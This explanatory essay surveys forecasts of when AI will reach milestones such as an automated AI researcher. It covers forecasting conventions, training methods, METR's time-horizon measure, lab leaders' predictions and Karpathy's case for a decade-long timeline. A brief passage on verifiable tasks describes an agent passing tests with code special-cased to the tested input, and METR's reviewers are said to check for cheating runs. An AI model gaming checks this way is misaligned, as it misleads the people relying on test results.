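# Arguments for longer AI timelines: reliability, data and learning efficiency

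## What is being forecast, and how the models are trained

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated milestone. Careful forecasters give a probability distribution over many future years, because nobody has good enough evidence to pick one. Most people in the debate ultimately care about transformative AI, meaning AI whose effect on the world would be comparable to that of the industrial revolution. Its arrival is hard to date directly, so forecasters usually predict a milestone that is easier to recognise, such as a system that can take over the work of an AI researcher.

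The years differ a great deal. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development by much. They write for the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, and they published this in November 2026. About a year earlier, in October 2025, Andrej Karpathy, who had worked at OpenAI in its early days, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, that it would take about ten years to make AI agents work properly. (An agent is a model that pursues a task over many steps, using tools such as a terminal or a browser.)

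Some of that gap is real disagreement. Some of it comes from the two forecasts being about different things.

### The milestones

Karpathy's milestone is an agent that people would hire in place of someone who works for them now. In October 2025 he said nobody would do this, because the models lacked intelligence, could not operate a computer well and did not remember what they were told. Staff at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, have since tried something close to this test. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and marked the results by the standard they apply to colleagues. The best two models averaged 65%. A month later, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reported that none of six models, including the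 two in the title, met the standard for an employee. These tests cover only one small organisation's work, but they are a fair reading of what Karpathy meant.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is the most popular milestone, but its definition is the least settled. Roughly, it means AI that can do most intellectual work a person can. Karpathy recalls that when OpenAI started, the term meant a system that could do any economically valuable task at human level or better. People then dropped physical work from the definition, which he considers a major concession because he guesses that only 10% to 20% of the economy is work one could do from home. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, narrows the definition further, to matching most human experts at most intellectual tasks one can do with a computer, and he judges the newest models "almost" AGI by that standard. Two people could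 therefore agree on exactly what a model can do in November 2026 and still disagree about whether AGI is years away or nearly here.

The AI Futures Project avoids the word where it can. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) sets out a series of narrower milestones, and the four that matter most here run from easiest to hardest:

| Milestone | What the AI can do |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder | All of an AI company's coding, so that it replaces the entire coding staff |
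| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | All of AI research, so that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers working without AI |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | Better work than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Artificial superintelligence | Virtually all cognitive tasks, with a lead over the best humans twice as large as their lead over the median professional |

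The first two differ in "research taste", the skill of choosing directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. An SAR could be hopeless at tasks outside AI research, such as laying out a brochure, but TED-AI could not.

This lets us compare the two opening forecasts. Karpathy's agent is much less capable than TED-AI, since an intern is not a top expert in every field. Lifland and colleagues give TED-AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028, so they must think an agent worth hiring is at least that likely by then. Karpathy's guess implies that such an agent will arrive around 2035. Accounting for different definitions narrows many disputes about timelines, but these two forecasts still disagree.

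Full automation of work is at the far end of the milestones being forecast, and small changes of wording move the predicted date by decades. The AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey of AI academics whose median answer was 2047 for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, and 2116 for machines that can take over every occupation.

### Most likely year and median

People who assign the same probabilities to the same milestone can still name different years, because some report the most likely year and others the median. Suppose someone gives a milestone a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 8% in 2030, and spreads the other 47% thinly over the following decades. The most likely year, or mode, is 2027, even though this person thinks there is an 80% chance that the milestone won't arrive that year. The median, the date by which the chance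 of arrival reaches 50%, falls in 2030, because the first three years add up to only 45%.

Real forecasts have this lopsided shape because delays can be very long, while nothing can arrive earlier than now. In December 2025, Eli Lifland put his median for an Automated Coder at mid-2032. He gave a 10% chance that it would come by mid-2027, five years before his median, and a 10% chance that it would come after 2085, more than fifty years after his median.

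Some newspapers have confused the most likely year with the median. When *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, its authors' most likely year was 2027, but the median of its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, was already 2028, and Lifland's was 2031. Around the turn of the year the group released a new model. Several newspapers, including the *Guardian* and the *Washington Post*, compared the old most likely year with new figures based on medians and reported that the group had backed down. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* responded in January 2026 with the full record, which showed that Kokotajlo's median had moved about two and a half years later, from 2028 to December 2030.

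Words such as "likely" make forecasts hard to compare. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of an SAR in 2027 under 50%, "but not so far under", while Lifland and colleagues call it likely. The two views fall on opposite sides of 50% but could still be close. With companies, it can be unclear whether they have a specific probability in mind at all. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* examines Anthropic's prediction and finds its wording inconsistent, since "we expect" suggests a probability above 50% while other statements are harder to read that way.

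Translating forecasts into common terms does not resolve every disagreement. Epoch AI points out that two people can expect models to score equally well on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, while one expects AGI much later because they think the scores are a weaker guide to real work. It gives this as a crucial difference between Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize who has argued for timelines of several decades. Much of the case for longer timelines similarly rests on doubts about what the scores imply, rather than about the scores themselves.

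### Capability and adoption

The dispute between short and long timelines is about when a capability will exist, not when it will change the economy. Mowshowitz lists these as separate timelines, and Karpathy expects a long lag between them. Karpathy looked for the effects of computers and the iPhone in economic growth figures and could not find them, because each spread so gradually that the growth trend did not change. He expects the same of AI. Someone could agree with him about adoption and still believe that TED-AI will arrive in 2028.

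In practice, it is hard to separate evidence of missing capability from evidence of slow adoption. Karpathy told Patel about a prediction by Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of deep learning, that the job of radiologist would disappear. The profession has grown instead, although computer vision has become very good at reading scans. Radiologists also deal with patients and a great deal of messy surrounding work, which software that reads scans cannot do, so what looks like slow adoption is partly missing capability. Hong and colleagues make a similar point about AI in general: its economic impact seems to be growing more slowly than its benchmark scores, partly because benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade. Weak economic impact is therefore some evidence of missing capability, but slow adoption can also contribute to it.

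### How a model learns to fix a bug

The arguments for longer timelines mostly depend on how the models learn, and a small example can illustrate the basics. An online shop charges its customers for everything in the basket except the last item, because the loop that adds up the prices stops one item too early.

**Pretraining** comes first. A model is a mathematical function with up to about a trillion adjustable numbers, called weights. Developers run text through it, most of it from the internet, and have it predict each next token, a unit about three-quarters of an English word long. The penalty for each prediction is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is zero when the model was certain of the correct token, and it grows without limit as *p* approaches zero. The training procedure adjusts the weights slightly to reduce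 the penalty, over trillions of tokens. The text includes many examples of code with faulty loops that people posted online, each followed by someone else's repair, and predicting the repairs requires the model to learn something about loops. In Karpathy's account, the model gains factual knowledge and a general ability to recognise and continue patterns, though the knowledge is only a "hazy recollection" of the text. Patel calculates that one version of Llama 3, an open model from Meta, has room in its weights for about 0.07 bits per token of training text. A shorter round of training on sample conversations then turns the text predictor into an assistant.

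**Reinforcement learning** starts from that assistant. Developers give the model the shop's code and the customers' complaint, and let it make perhaps a hundred attempts (called rollouts or episodes) at a fix. Each attempt can run to thousands of tokens of reasoning, edits and commands. A program then runs the shop's tests and gives the whole attempt a single score, 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail. If four attempts pass, the average score is 0.04. A common version of the method weights each attempt by its score minus the average, so every token in a passing attempt becomes more likely, with weight 0.96, and every token in a failing one becomes slightly less likely, with weight −0.04. This means that if a passing attempt first spent a long time editing the wrong file, training reinforces those edits along with the fix. But nobody has to write an example solution, and the model can find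 repairs that no human would have thought of.

**In-context learning** is a model's use of information in its current input, without any change to its weights. A programmer at the shop pastes in the code with a note that prices are in cents and that the company has its own rounding routine. The model was not trained on this routine, but it uses it correctly in the repair because the note is part of its current input. Karpathy compares this to working memory. Patel calculates that the same Llama model holds about 320 kilobytes for each token of its current input, some 35 million times what its weights can store per token of training text. The model loses this information when the session ends. The next session starts from the same weights, so the programmer has to supply the note again. In 2025 Karpathy listed continual learning, meaning lasting improvement from experience after a model has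 gone into use, among the abilities that models lacked.

**Verifiable tasks** are those whose results a computer can check quickly and automatically. The loop repair is one, since the tests take seconds to run. If the shop's owner asks whether to rebuild the whole checkout system or keep patching it, nobody will know the right answer for a year or two, and people may argue about it even then. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*, gives choosing a new research direction as a similar example. Reinforcement learning has driven the gains in coding and mathematics because it can score millions of attempts there quickly and automatically. It is much harder to apply where success is vague or slow to appear. Even verifiable tasks have loopholes. An agent could pass the shop's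 tests with code that returns the right total only for the one basket the tests use.

### The time horizon

Both sides rely heavily on one measure of progress, the 50% time horizon. It is the length of task, measured by how long humans take to do it, at which a model succeeds half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure. The paper came from METR, an independent non-profit that evaluates AI models.

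METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do most of the tasks as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. An agent then attempts each task six times, and reviewers look for runs in which it cheated. Finally METR fits a logistic curve, which gives the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*:

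P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

Here *h* is the 50% horizon, since the formula gives one half when *t* equals *h*, and *k* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is two hours and, for simplicity, *k* is 1, the model succeeds 80% of the time on half-hour tasks and reaches 99% only on tasks of about 73 seconds or less. METR publishes 50% and 80% horizons but no 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, all of them very short.

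A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours; when agents succeed, they are usually several times faster. The even chance of success is an average across tasks of that length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always solved a third, never solved another third and was inconsistent on the rest. The human times come from people new to the project, so agents should be compared with recent hires or freelancers. Like the loop repair, nearly all the tasks are self-contained and verifiable, which is not true of most jobs.

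The measure is also less precise than a single line on a chart suggests. In January, METR (2026) gave error bars of about a factor of two in each direction, and noted that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve viewing and operating a screen than for software tasks. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that equal multiples of human time are not equally difficult steps for an AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. By May 2026, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. It added longer and more open-ended tasks in November, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the abilities most relevant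 to AI research are still getting harder to measure.

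## What the labs forecast and why

The leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind expect AI that matches or beats top human experts within roughly one to four years. Few of them give a probability, and most attach a condition, usually that progress continues at its present rate.

### What their leaders expect

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, forecasts what he calls powerful AI, or "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". This would be perhaps 50 million AI workers, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, or roughly a very large number of copies of TED-AI. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he wrote that it could be as little as one or two years away but also considerably further. He was bolder in another passage, quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), where he wrote that if the exponential trend continues, it "cannot possibly be more than a few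 years" before AI beats humans at essentially everything.

By June, Amodei based his forecast on the scaling laws, the observed pattern that models improve as developers use more computing power. He wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that powerful AI is likely if this pattern holds for another year or two. That points to a date between mid-2027 and mid-2028. He gave no new date in the opening argument of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, but he thought progress had become drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI.

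If AI takes over that work completely, models will design and train their own successors, which is called recursive self-improvement. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argued in June that models could become capable of this "in the near future" (Axios, *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors*, 2026). In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, he and Marina Favaro leave the year as "20XX" and concede that recursive self-improvement is not inevitable.

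Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, is vaguer. On a podcast released on 6 December 2026, he said humanity was "on the eve of the singularity". *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026) describes the singularity as a hypothetical point at which AI advances beyond human control and comprehension. Altman also said he found it hard to have a strong intuition about what much smarter models could do, or how quickly.

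*Research acceleration* (2026), from his company OpenAI, sets March 2028 as the goal for an automated AI researcher that can advance deep learning under human supervision. This is an easier milestone than an SAR, because a company could have such a system and still rely on its best human researchers. The AI Futures Project, an outside group of forecasters, expects an SAR in 2027, which is earlier than OpenAI's official goal for the easier milestone.

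Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind is the most cautious of the three chief executives. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, he gave a 50% chance that a system with all human cognitive abilities would exist by the end of the decade. He expected coding and mathematics to be automated first because their answers are easy to check. In the natural sciences, somebody has to run an experiment to check an answer, and he thought models still could not come up with the right question. People with much longer timelines give similar reasons.

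Several of these leaders now want to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and Altman wants limits on how fast and how far self-improvement can go. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects and hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common, according to *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026). If such slowdowns happen and AGI comes late, the delay won't show that the models had run into a technical obstacle.

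It is unclear how much delay a partial restriction would cause. In August OpenAI moved work on its new model, GPT-6 Astra, into more secure research environments. Over the following week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%, but about 85% of the freed computing power went to other models.

### Why they expect it soon

The labs' most basic argument is that models have improved steadily with computing power for more than a decade, despite many predictions that they would stop improving. In November 2026 Pachocki published the trend in OpenAI's pretraining loss, the average penalty for errors in predicting the next token, going back to GPT-3.5. Kaplan (2026) responded with Anthropic's trend in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Loss has fallen over time at both companies.

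Researchers often convert the loss *L* into perplexity, *e*^*L*. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. The two curves are good evidence that pretraining still works. They leave out reinforcement learning, as Kaplan points out, and they can't be used to predict when a model will be able to run a laboratory.

The labs add that known weaknesses have kept shrinking without any change of paradigm. On SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can repair real bugs in open-source software, scores rose from the low single digits to near the maximum in two years. CORE-Bench tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly solved the benchmark fifteen months later. Anthropic suggests that research taste might improve in the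 same way, since models once failed to explain why a joke was funny and then learned to. But the company considers it unclear whether today's training methods can produce that kind of judgement.

Anthropic's evidence on taste itself is interesting but thin. Its researchers searched real work sessions from early 2026 for moments when a person took a wrong turn, and found 129. They showed versions of Claude, Anthropic's model, each session up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the person's or the model's step was better. Anthropic's best model of November 2025 won 51% of the time, and its best of April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview, won 64%.

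But in these cases the person was known to have gone wrong. In 127 other cases, where the person's next step had been strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. The improvement between models is evidence that their judgement is getting better, but the 64% is not evidence that any model has better judgement than a researcher.

In another experiment, Claude agents took on a whole project, studying whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share recovered of the performance gap between the weak supervisor and a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents recovered 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing power, and designed every experiment. This is a very impressive result, but the task was verifiable, people had picked the problem and written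 the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

Clark and Favaro also argue that progress can speed up even if models never acquire good research taste. New ideas as important as the Transformer, the design behind today's models, arrive years apart. In between, researchers mostly make something bigger, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and Claude is already good at this. If a few people keep choosing the direction and models do everything else, each person can steer far more work.

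The labs acknowledge that progress could stall. More data and computing power might not produce judgement, in which case the field would need a new idea, or chips and electricity might run short. They think a stall unlikely because every ability they can measure has followed the same curve without slowing.

This is a strong argument about measurable abilities. But most people with longer timelines worry about abilities that lack a good test, so an unbroken record on tests only partly answers them. Anthropic's best reply is its data on its staff's most open-ended coding problems, where the engineer does not know what the answer will look like. Claude's success rate on these problems rose from 26% to 76% in the six months to May 2026. Another copy of Claude graded the results, which is a reason for some caution, but the rise is too large to dismiss.

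### How much of the labs' own work AI does

The labs have an unusual source of evidence in their own use of AI. In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic polled 130 members of its research teams in March, and the median respondent reported about four times as much output with Mythos Preview as without any AI.

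None of this means that research is going four or eight times as fast. Anthropic thinks the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, and expects that the true gain in March was somewhat below fourfold. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* had already judged an earlier staff survey to be little evidence because of its size, its framing and the difficulty people have with such estimates. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* also doubted the fourfold figure, and added that a true fourfold gain would justify radically shorter timelines.

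Some of the gap between code and progress is simple arithmetic. If AI makes a share *p* of the work *s* times faster and leaves the rest alone, Amdahl's law gives the overall gain:

speedup = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Suppose engineers spend half their time writing code, and AI makes the coding eight times faster. The whole job becomes only about 1.8 times faster, because the other half takes as long as before. Anthropic has already run into this limit, because people now struggle to review code as fast as Claude produces it.

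Much of the extra output is also work that nobody would have done otherwise. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge thought the job would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but Anthropic probably would not have spent four years of an engineer's time on them.

By August, Anthropic's estimate of how much AI was speeding up its research overall was more modest than its staff's. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that AI had made the company's research significantly faster, but that the company did not yet believe it was twice as fast. METR's outside assessment in the autumn found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its earlier pace, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

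In September Anthropic tried to measure AI's share of the research directly. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing regular figures on this, on how well people oversee agents, and on where computing power goes. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reported the main result, that Claude now led about a quarter of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February.

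Anthropic counts work as "AI-led" when the model does most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. This is one step below the top of a scale from Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records, internal messages and other documents and sorted them into categories. Claude then studied how staff carry out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the level. AI was at least a collaborator in over 90% of the work and fully autonomous in none of it.

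A rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is very fast, even allowing for possible bias when a model grades work by models from its own family. The remaining work may not go as quickly, because people have presumably handed over the easiest tasks first.

OpenAI's numbers are similar in kind. By mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, where an agent-workday is eight hours of an agent running. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this shows how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at OpenAI's public prices, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. Experiments per researcher reached a record, though OpenAI notes that it also had much more computing power. High-level planning remained a minimal part of the agents' output.

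### Whether OpenAI has its research intern

OpenAI set itself two goals in October 2025, when Sam Altman announced that the company was on track to have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by 2028 (Bellan, 2025, *Sam Altman says openai will have a 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028*). On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had met the first goal. It defines an intern as a system that can carry out "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

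Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) objects that OpenAI set the goal, defined it, took the measurements and judged the result. The objection is fair, and OpenAI's evidence is mostly about how much its staff use agents. The most relevant figure covers tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, well short of a few days. People had to step in at least once in over half of the successful ones.

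Still, the definition includes human direction, so a system that needs help can meet it, and most managers would expect to help a human intern at least that often. The goal as OpenAI words it has probably been reached. It is much easier than the name may suggest, because it doesn't require the system to learn the job over a summer and need less help by the end, as a student might.

The March 2028 goal will be harder to meet just by defining it loosely. Kahn describes it as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input. In August, OpenAI's researchers were still choosing what to work on rather than leaving that to AI.

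### How earlier predictions turned out

Amodei made the best-known prediction whose deadline has passed. In March 2025 he told the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months (by September 2025), and perhaps essentially all of it within a year (by March 2026).

Amodei was too early. Even at Anthropic, which has every reason to use its own models heavily, the measured share of merged code written by Claude was above 80% in May 2026, fourteen months after he spoke. The company's leaders put the share at 90% or more if scripts and experimental code are counted, and the lower figure misses some of what Claude writes. His forecast was further off for the rest of the world. In June 2026 he made the much smaller claim that AI writes most of the code at major AI companies.

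But dismissing him in March 2025 would have been a larger mistake, because AI's share of the code at Anthropic went from almost nothing to a large majority in little more than a year. The prediction was arguably most wrong in implying that such a share would matter so much. Redwood Research guessed in October 2025 that even a 90% share would make engineers less than twice as productive, since AI lets people easily produce a lot of code that has very little value.

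Altman wrote in January 2025 that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce. Coding agents came into use in 2025, and the amount of code per engineer at Anthropic began to rise. But at OpenAI, the median researcher still used them only modestly at the start of 2026, and the agents' total working time first exceeded the humans' in about June. Altman was about half a year early for his own research staff, and earlier still for most other companies.

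Many of the labs' other forecasts are impossible to score. In 2024 Amodei wrote that powerful AI could come as early as 2026. It has not come, but that doesn't make the forecast wrong, because he gave 2026 only as the earliest possible date. Anthropic's prediction of AGI by early 2027 will be a better test, although people will first have to agree on what the company meant.

These are very few cases, but they suggest a crude correction. Amodei predicted the 90% share within six months, and it took more than twice that long at the company best placed to achieve it. If his January 2026 forecast of one to two years is wrong by a similar factor, powerful AI would take roughly two and a half to five years, arriving between mid-2028 and the start of 2031. That would be an embarrassing miss for a forecast of one year, but still well short of the decade or more that the sceptics expect.

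### Incentives and inside knowledge

The obvious reason to distrust these forecasts is that the labs profit from them. Investors pay more for a company that may soon automate most intellectual work. Fortune (2026) noted that Anthropic was worth almost $1 trillion and was preparing to sell shares to the public when it published its June warning about recursive self-improvement. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) adds that the company was boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion and was leading the race it proposed to slow. Altman promised in December that OpenAI's next class of models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe (*AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'*, Deccan Chronicle, 2026).

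This is a reason to discount the forecasts somewhat, but not to ignore them. *RSI Is the New AGI* quotes a post in which Mollick found some marketing and "a lot of very sincere beliefs" in Anthropic's June essay. Anthropic has also published figures that make its models look less transformative, such as its estimate that the speed of research had not yet doubled. And a speed limit could cost these companies a lot of money, although the leading company has less to fear from one than its competitors do.

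The labs' defenders reply that the leaders have seen models that nobody else has. This is true, and it gives them an advantage. Anthropic's researchers were working with Mythos Preview before outsiders could, and OpenAI had evidence in early August of what Astra could do, about a month before it began to release the model. In both cases, the advantage lasted only weeks or months. It should make the leaders better at predicting next year's models, but it helps much less in predicting whether some obstacle will hold AI back for a decade, because both sides expect unreleased models to be better than their predecessors.

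Outsiders also cannot check most of what the labs know. *When AI Builds AI* (January 2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, complains that the evidence on how far AI has automated AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by the companies. Anthropic gave METR inside access for an assessment but then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The company's reason was that the details could help other developers go faster. Anthropic has since begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders it has promised access like an employee's.

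## Why some practitioners expect a decade or more

Andrej Karpathy led Tesla's work on self-driving cars from 2017 to 2022. When he made his ten-year forecast in October 2025, he was using coding agents every day and called them extremely impressive. But he was irritated that others in the industry had been calling 2025 the year of agents, and he proposed "the decade of agents" instead. His interview with Patel circulated widely and is one of the clearest cases for a long timeline from someone who has built these systems.

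### Karpathy's argument

Karpathy talked his way through the subject rather than setting out a proof, but his reasoning comes to roughly this:

1. An agent worth hiring has to be intelligent enough for the job, handle images and sound as well as text, operate a computer, and remember what people tell it. The models of October 2025 fell short on all of these.
2. Researchers can solve each of these problems, but each is difficult.
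3. AI advances through many improvements at once, at roughly the pace of the past decade, and no single breakthrough will suddenly make everything else easy.
4. Respected people in the field have repeatedly expected progress sooner than it came.

Therefore, an agent worth hiring is about ten years away.

He had good evidence that the abilities were missing. He had just spent over a month writing nanochat, a small program that covers every step of building a chatbot like ChatGPT, and found that agents were little help with its unusual code. Anyone could confirm that a model forgot a conversation once the session ended. But he was observing the models of 2025, and somebody has to repeat these observations for each new generation.

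His view that the problems are solvable was an expert's judgement, with some reasoning behind it. For memory, he could already sketch a solution. He thinks people review the day's events in their sleep and store some of what they learned permanently. A model could do something similar by reviewing its recent work, writing practice material from it, and training a small set of extra weights for each user on that material. No model at the time had an equivalent process.

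Karpathy had studied the pace of progress a few years earlier by rebuilding a neural network that Yann LeCun, another pioneer of deep learning, designed in 1989 to read handwritten digits. Using algorithms developed in the 33 years since, he quickly halved the network's error rate. To get much further, he also needed ten times as much training data and much longer training. He concluded that data, hardware, software and algorithms all have to improve together, and that none of them contributes much more than the rest.

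This is decent evidence about what progress consists of but weak evidence about how fast it will happen. If companies put far more money and people into all four, the same mix of improvements could arrive in much less than ten years.

Karpathy also drew on his own failure. In OpenAI's early years, much of the field was training agents to play video games, which he now considers a misstep. His own project, an agent that operated web pages with a keyboard and mouse, was closer to office work but came far too early. An agent that starts out pressing keys at random almost never completes a task, so it almost never receives a reward it can learn from. Developers now build such agents on top of language models, which provide a great deal of knowledge. Karpathy concluded that people keep trying to build the complete agent before they have the necessary parts, and he suspected that some parts were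 still missing.

Karpathy got from all this to ten years by intuition, as he said himself. Patel asked him why it would take a decade and not one year or fifty. He answered that he had spent about 15 years watching people make predictions and seeing how they turned out, and that when he averaged it all out, "it just feels like a decade to me". He didn't list past predictions or estimate how late the predicted events usually were. An expert's intuition about his own field deserves some weight, but it can't establish that the answer is ten years rather than five or twenty.

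Two experiences lengthened his estimate. At Tesla, each further nine of reliability had taken about as much work as the one before. He had also found that models were poor at writing code without precedent, so he doubted that they would soon speed up AI research very much.

Karpathy's forecast depends heavily on his doubt that AI will sharply speed up AI research. He thinks computers have been helping people build better computers for decades, through compilers, code editors and search engines, and he expects coding agents to continue this gradual process without a sudden jump. If he is wrong, the problems on his list could be solved in two or three years, even if they would have taken ten at the old pace of research.

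### How far he was from everyone else

After the interview, Karpathy wrote that ten years "should otherwise be a very bullish timeline for AGI" (Roytburg, 2025, *Did an OpenAI cofounder just pop the AI bubble?*). In another post, quoted in FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Six Months Later* (2025), he called his timelines "5-10X pessimistic" by the standards of a San Francisco AI party but still optimistic compared with those of a growing number of AI sceptics. That ratio implies that the party guests expected AGI in one or two years.

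Careful forecasters were much closer to Karpathy than the party guests were. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that contributed to *AI 2027*, collected the views of the scenario's other forecasters at the time. Daniel Kokotajlo's median was 2029 and Eli Lifland's was roughly 2032. These dates are not all for the same milestone, but Lifland and Karpathy were only about three years apart. The gap became large in 2026, when Lifland moved his forecasts much earlier.

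Karpathy's current forecast is hard to know. Wiblin (2026) recounts in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that Karpathy reversed his low opinion of agents two months after the interview. In May 2026 he joined Anthropic, although he had told Patel the previous autumn that he didn't think he would make a unique difference at a leading lab. The Next Web's *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic to supercharge Claude’s pre-training with AI* describes his job as building a team that uses Claude to speed up pretraining, which is close to what he had doubted models could do.

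Karpathy wrote in his announcement that the next few years at the frontier would be "especially formative" (quoted in Chowdhry 2026, *Anthropic*). He gave no date, and he does not appear to have publicly restated or withdrawn his ten-year forecast since, so we can't be sure it is still his view. His new job doesn't show that he agrees with Anthropic's leaders either, since someone who expects AGI in 2035 could also find the next few years formative.

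### Whether the next decade will be like the last

Zvi Mowshowitz replied to the interview soon after it came out, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy* (2025). He wrote that a decade "seems like an eternity" for useful agents. In his view, a lack of context and trouble with particular tasks, such as the details of operating a computer, mostly held agents back outside coding. He thought developers could fix much of this quickly if they put in the work. He found a decade less strange if Karpathy meant full AGI.

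More fundamentally, Mowshowitz objected to the idea that 2025 to 2035 would resemble 2015 to 2025. Investment had become enormous, AI was already helping to build better AI, and developers kept finding new ways to use more computing power. He agreed that the early, failed attempts to build agents had come too soon, but observed that new abilities tend to follow quickly once the groundwork exists.

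He also disputed that every ingredient has to improve together. If developers had to keep one ingredient of GPT-3 unchanged, such as its architecture, but could use modern methods and budgets for everything else, they would presumably work around the outdated part and still build a far better model.

His objection about the pace of progress is strong, and Anthropic's and OpenAI's figures for 2026 on how much of their own work AI does have made it stronger. The thought experiment is less convincing, because an old architecture is a worse version of something the model already has, whereas lasting memory was missing altogether. It isn't obvious that more data or computing power could substitute for that memory.

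Mowshowitz accepted that Karpathy's trouble with coding models was relevant evidence for longer timelines. In November 2026 he wrote that, unless someone slows development down, he would be surprised but not shocked if there were still nothing close to an SAR by the end of 2028.

### Patel's case in 2025

Dwarkesh Patel says he is a commentator rather than a practitioner, but his June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025) made a more specific version of the argument than Karpathy's.

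Patel had spent over a hundred hours trying to get models to help produce his podcast by tidying transcripts, picking out clips and drafting essays with him. These are short, self-contained tasks with text as both input and output, so the models should have been very good at them. He rated the models five out of ten, which he considered impressive, but he still hired people. His human editors had become excellent by noticing what worked and making many small adjustments. A model could pick up his taste during a session but lost it before the next one.

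He compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving written notes about the mistake to the next student, who has never played. No set of notes would be good enough to teach someone to play. Longer instructions to a model have the same problem, because much of what an experienced worker knows is hard to write down.

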